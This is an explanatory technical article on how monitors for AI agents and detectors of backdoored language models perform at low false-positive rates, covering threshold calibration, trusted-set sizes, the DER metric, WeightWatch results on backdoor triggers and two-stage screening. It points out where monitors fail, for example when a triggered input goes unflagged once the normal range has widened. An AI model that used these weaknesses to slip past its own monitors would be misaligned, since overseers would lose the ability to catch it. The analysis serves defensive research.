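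A low share of correct flags can still be acceptable. If a review costs $50 and catching an anomaly prevents $50,000 of harm, reviews are worth the money as long as more than one flag in 1,000 is correct. The detector in the first row meets that standard, but its 10,089 reviews would cost $504,450.

Most experiments don't reveal this problem, because anomalies are common in their test sets. If half the inputs were anomalous, 99% of the inputs flagged by the detector in the first row would be anomalies.

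False alarms also add up when a detector checks the same task several times. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies monitors for AI agents, which may take many steps to finish a task. If each check of a harmless task has a probability $p$ of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 5% per check, that is 40% for 10 checks and 64% for 20. If the checks are not independent, the probability for 10 checks can range from 5%, if any task that triggers a false alarm does so at every check, to 50%, if no task triggers more than one. The rate per task therefore cannot be calculated from a study that reports only the rate per check.

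### Setting a threshold from trusted data

To target a false-positive rate of 1%, a defender could score 1,000 trusted inputs and flag any later input that scores above the tenth-highest trusted score. The actual false-positive rate can differ greatly from the target.

Using the same trusted inputs to build a detector and to set its threshold can make the false-positive rate much higher than intended. Suppose a detector estimates the mean and covariance of 1,000-dimensional activations from 2,000 trusted inputs, and scores each input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the scores of those inputs average about 1,000. New inputs from the same distribution average about 2,000, because the estimated covariance fits the original inputs too closely. A threshold set on the original inputs would therefore flag practically every new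 input, even though all of them are normal. The defender can avoid this by setting aside some trusted inputs for choosing the threshold.

Anomalies overlooked in the trusted set can raise the threshold so far that the detector misses later anomalies. Suppose 0.2% of the trusted inputs are anomalies that score higher than every normal input. A threshold that flags 0.1% of the trusted set will then catch only about half of the later anomalies of that kind. A defender who wants a very low false-positive rate therefore needs a trusted set with an even lower share of anomalies.

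The false-positive rate can exceed its target if later normal inputs are harder than the trusted ones, even with a clean trusted set and a separate sample for setting the threshold. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for trusted inputs, 1 for harder normal inputs and 4 for anomalies. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of trusted inputs but 9.2% of the harder normal ones. The AUROC for separating anomalies from the harder normal inputs is still 0.98.

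| Target false-positive rate | Threshold | Actual rate on harder normal inputs | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 26% | 99% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.2% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.8% | 82% |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 0.055% | 40% |

As the target gets stricter, the actual rate rises from about 5 times the target in the first row to about 55 times in the last. If all the normal inputs in the earlier example were of the harder kind, the 1% threshold would produce about 92,000 false alarms instead of 9,999. A defender with enough verified hard inputs could restore the 1% rate by raising the threshold to 3.33, but would then catch only 75% of anomalies.

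Probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, fail in similar ways in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four language models. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On distilled models, which learn by imitating another model, the same probes flagged 38–68% of those prompts.

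*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found a comparable problem with a detector of AI-written text. The detector's threshold was meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, based on benchmark samples of human writing. On web pages old enough that AI-written text should have been negligible, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones.

Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead adjust the threshold using running statistics of recent scores. This would help if normal inputs gradually became harder, but it would hurt detection if anomalies became more common. For example, if 5% of inputs are anomalous, a threshold that always flags the highest-scoring 1% of recent inputs can catch at most a fifth of the anomalies.

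Johnston and colleagues reported only AUROCs for the quirky models, so we don't know how many of the hard normal questions a threshold chosen using the easy ones would flag.

### How many trusted inputs a low rate needs

Even without a shift, a small trusted set cannot support a very low false-positive rate. Suppose the defender uses the highest score among $m$ trusted inputs as the threshold. If the true rate at some threshold were $\alpha$, the chance that none of the $m$ inputs scored above it would be $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most $\alpha$, the defender needs

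$$m \geq \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Target false-positive rate | Trusted inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

These minimums are low because they assume the strictest threshold the trusted set allows. With 59 inputs, the false-positive rate will average about 1.7%, well below the 5% target, so the detector misses anomalies it could have caught while staying within the target. More data allows a lower threshold. For a 5% target, Gao had to use the highest of 69 normal scores as the threshold on one task, but could use the 12th-highest of 372 on another. On a third task, with only 23 normal examples, no threshold met even a 10% target, so Gao's procedure did not set one.

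A separate set of 313 trusted examples, the number in the language-model experiments on functional attribution, would be just enough to support a false-positive rate of 1%. Estimating the rate accurately takes more data than showing that it is below some limit. A standard error of about 20% of the rate requires around 25 false alarms, which means 25,000 normal inputs if the rate is 0.1%.

A detector that runs many tests on each input needs more data still. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, propose a method called WeightWatch for finding behaviour that someone has added to a language model by fine-tuning it. The method has three steps:

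1. Subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, and find the directions in which they differ most.
2. Run the model on ordinary conversations, and record the highest and lowest similarity between its activations and each direction.
3. Flag any later input whose similarity to some direction falls outside that range.

If the normal inputs all come from one distribution, the latest of $n$ inputs has a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new high in any given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. WeightWatch uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers, so the bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The real rate may be much lower, because one unusual input can set records in many directions at once.

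### What a Defense Effectiveness Rating means

The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which Keenan and colleagues used for image models, combines the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer, with accuracy on clean inputs:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{Acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is how much the defence reduces the attack success rate, and $\Delta_{\text{Acc}}$ is how much it reduces clean accuracy. Some of the defences repair the model, while others reject suspicious inputs. To compare the two kinds, Keenan and colleagues counted every rejected input as mishandled. Rejecting a triggered input therefore stops an attack, and rejecting a clean input that the model would have classified correctly lowers accuracy.

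If the detector's flags are unrelated to whether the model would have been right, $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is roughly the original attack success rate times the true-positive rate, and $\Delta_{\text{Acc}}$ is roughly the original accuracy times the false-positive rate. When attacks nearly always succeed and clean accuracy is close to 1, this gives

$$\text{DER} \approx \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}.$$

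A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that rejects everything. Any value between 0.5 and 1 can come from many different pairs of error rates. For example, all of these give a DER of 0.93, about the average for the best online version of functional attribution:

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per million inputs, 100 anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0% | 0 |
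| 93% | 7% | About 70,000 |
| 100% | 14% | About 140,000 |

The first detector would be excellent for a small review team, but the other two would overwhelm it. DER is the same for all three because it gives a percentage point of missed attacks the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. It is in effect the detector's accuracy when half of the inputs are triggered, much like the score in the backdoor game.

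Lower clean accuracy reduces the penalty for false alarms, since some of them affect inputs that the model would have got wrong anyway. If clean accuracy is 60%, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 15% also scores 0.93. A weak attack lowers the maximum possible score. If only half of the triggered inputs succeed without a defence, even a perfect detector scores 0.75.

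Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER, which requires knowing which inputs contain a trigger. They did this to compare detectors fairly with other defences, and the scores show how well each detector could do with an ideal threshold. A defender who set the threshold from trusted data would score the same or lower. Choosing the best threshold also means that a detector cannot score below 0.5, because the threshold can always be set to flag nothing. Anti-backdoor learning, a repair method without this lower bound, scored 0.124 against one of the attacks on CIFAR-10, which implies that it greatly reduced clean accuracy.

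### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Some recent monitoring studies report how many bad cases a detector catches at a fixed false-positive rate. Gao's study allows a direct comparison between this measure and AUROC. It covers three tasks with enough data to set a threshold: recognising prompts about high-stakes situations, predicting whether a model will refuse a request, and predicting whether an agent will follow an instruction an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. The results below are for monitors that combine probes on the model's activations with information from the visible text. Gao set each threshold to keep the false-positive rate below the target with 95% confidence.

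| Task | AUROC | Target false-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 0.957 | 5% | 0.7% | 64% |
| High-stakes prompts | 0.957 | 10% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 5% | 2.4% | 72% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 10% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.799 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.799 | 10% | 20% | 58% |

Even with an AUROC above 0.93, more than a fifth of the cases went undetected at either target false-positive rate. The high-stakes figures partly reflect Gao's caution, since the actual false-positive rates were far below the targets. Catching 64% of cases with a false-positive rate of 0.7% is better than catching the same share with a rate of 5%.

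The 10% threshold failed for hidden instructions, flagging 18.7% or 20% of the safe cases, depending on the monitor. Gao calculated that the lower figure would have a probability of only about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though the test had only 75 cases containing safe attempts and 38 containing unsafe ones.

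Another monitor on this task had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% target. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC compares individual attempts, whereas the threshold had to allow for up to ten attempts at each task.

Training a monitor for a higher AUROC can make it worse at the threshold that matters. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to do well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% target rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% target lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

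Gao's probes were trained on labelled examples of both classes, which a mechanistic anomaly detector doesn't have. Their results suggest that even with these labels, AUROC can be much higher than the detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

WeightWatch needs the weights of the original model but no labelled anomalies. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on nine kinds of backdoored language model. It flagged at least 93% of triggered completions for eight of them and 67% for the ninth, with false-positive rates below 1%. They attribute the 67% to trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. The false-positive rate also stayed below 0.4% on exam questions, so a threshold can keep false positives low on inputs that differ from those used to set it.

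These figures apply to the first time a trigger appears. Each time WeightWatch flags an input, it widens the normal range to include that input, so a later triggered input could go unflagged if it were no more extreme.

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared WeightWatch with two other detectors on five of the models. One measures how much fine-tuning changed the activations, and the other, called BEAT, can only query the model. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each one caught:

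| Model | WeightWatch, below 2% false positives | Activation change, 2% | BEAT, 2% | BEAT, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

On the first model, BEAT does no better than chance at a false-positive rate of 2% but catches most triggers at 10%. Those two results are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.57 to 0.95.

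BEAT's developers had reported better results, and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the difference to the choice of normal inputs. BEAT's developers measured false alarms on 100 short prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan used a varied mix of conversations that included attempts to get around a model's safety training. A false-positive rate is therefore informative only with a description of the normal inputs used to measure it.

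### Two-stage screening

Keenan and colleagues suggest running functional attribution only on inputs that a faster detector has flagged, which can reduce false alarms as well as computing time. They would set a low threshold for the first detector so that it misses few anomalies.

*Agentic Security*, a 2026 review of AI systems that search for software vulnerabilities, gives the arithmetic. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the two stages make independent errors, their true-positive rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Suppose the first stage catches 99% of anomalies with a false-positive rate of 5%, and the second catches 90% with a rate of 1%. Together they catch 89.1% with a rate of 0.05%. In the example with one million inputs:

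| Arrangement | Inputs the second stage checks | Anomalies flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both stages | 50,094 | 89 | 500 | 15% |

The defender misses about one more anomaly but gets only a twentieth as many false alarms. Functional attribution took 12 seconds per input on Gemma. At that speed, the slower stage would need about 167 hours of computing instead of more than 3,300.

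The number of inputs that reach the second stage depends mainly on the first stage's false-positive rate. If $R$ is the first stage's true-positive rate and $F$ its false-positive rate, the share it passes on is

$$rR + (1-r)F.$$

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) illustrates this with images of cloth. The first stage caught all 20 defective images but also passed on 113 of the 229 good ones. More than half of all the images therefore went to the second stage, and 85% of those were false alarms. If only 1% of the images had shown a defect, the first stage would still have passed on about half of all the images, so rarer anomalies save little computing when the first stage flags this many normal inputs.

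Harder normal inputs can also overload the second stage. In the bell-curve example, a threshold meant to send 5% of normal inputs to the second stage sends 26% of the harder ones. If all the normal inputs were harder, the second stage would need about 865 hours instead of 167.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of this arithmetic, because an input that is unusual for harmless reasons may look suspicious to both detectors. *Agentic Security* models this by assuming that the second stage repeats some share of the first stage's mistakes. If it repeats 10% of them, the false alarms in the example rise from 500 to about 5,450, and the share of correct flags falls from 15% to 1.6%. If it repeats all of them, it removes no false alarms.

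Keenan and colleagues argue that functional attribution should complement activation-based detectors because it doesn't analyse activations, but they leave it to future research to measure how independent the two are. A useful measurement would include hard normal inputs, where shared mistakes seem most likely.

Other designs run the compute-intensive stage only on uncertain cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. A language model that uses more compute than the probe examines the inputs that score between them, so the distance between the thresholds determines how much extra compute is needed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sends the inputs whose probe scores are closest to the median to a more compute-intensive classifier, then averages the two scores.

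The median is a sensible place to look for uncertain cases when about half of the inputs are high-stakes. If only one input in 10,000 is anomalous, inputs near the median are almost certainly normal, and the uncertain ones are near the top of the ranking. A defender looking for rare anomalies should therefore send the highest-scoring inputs to the second stage.

Human reviewers can act as a third stage. If the two detectors make independent errors, they produce about 589 flags, and a team that checks 500 of them at random finds about 76 of the 100 anomalies. If the second detector repeats 10% of the first one's mistakes, checking 500 flags at random finds about eight anomalies.
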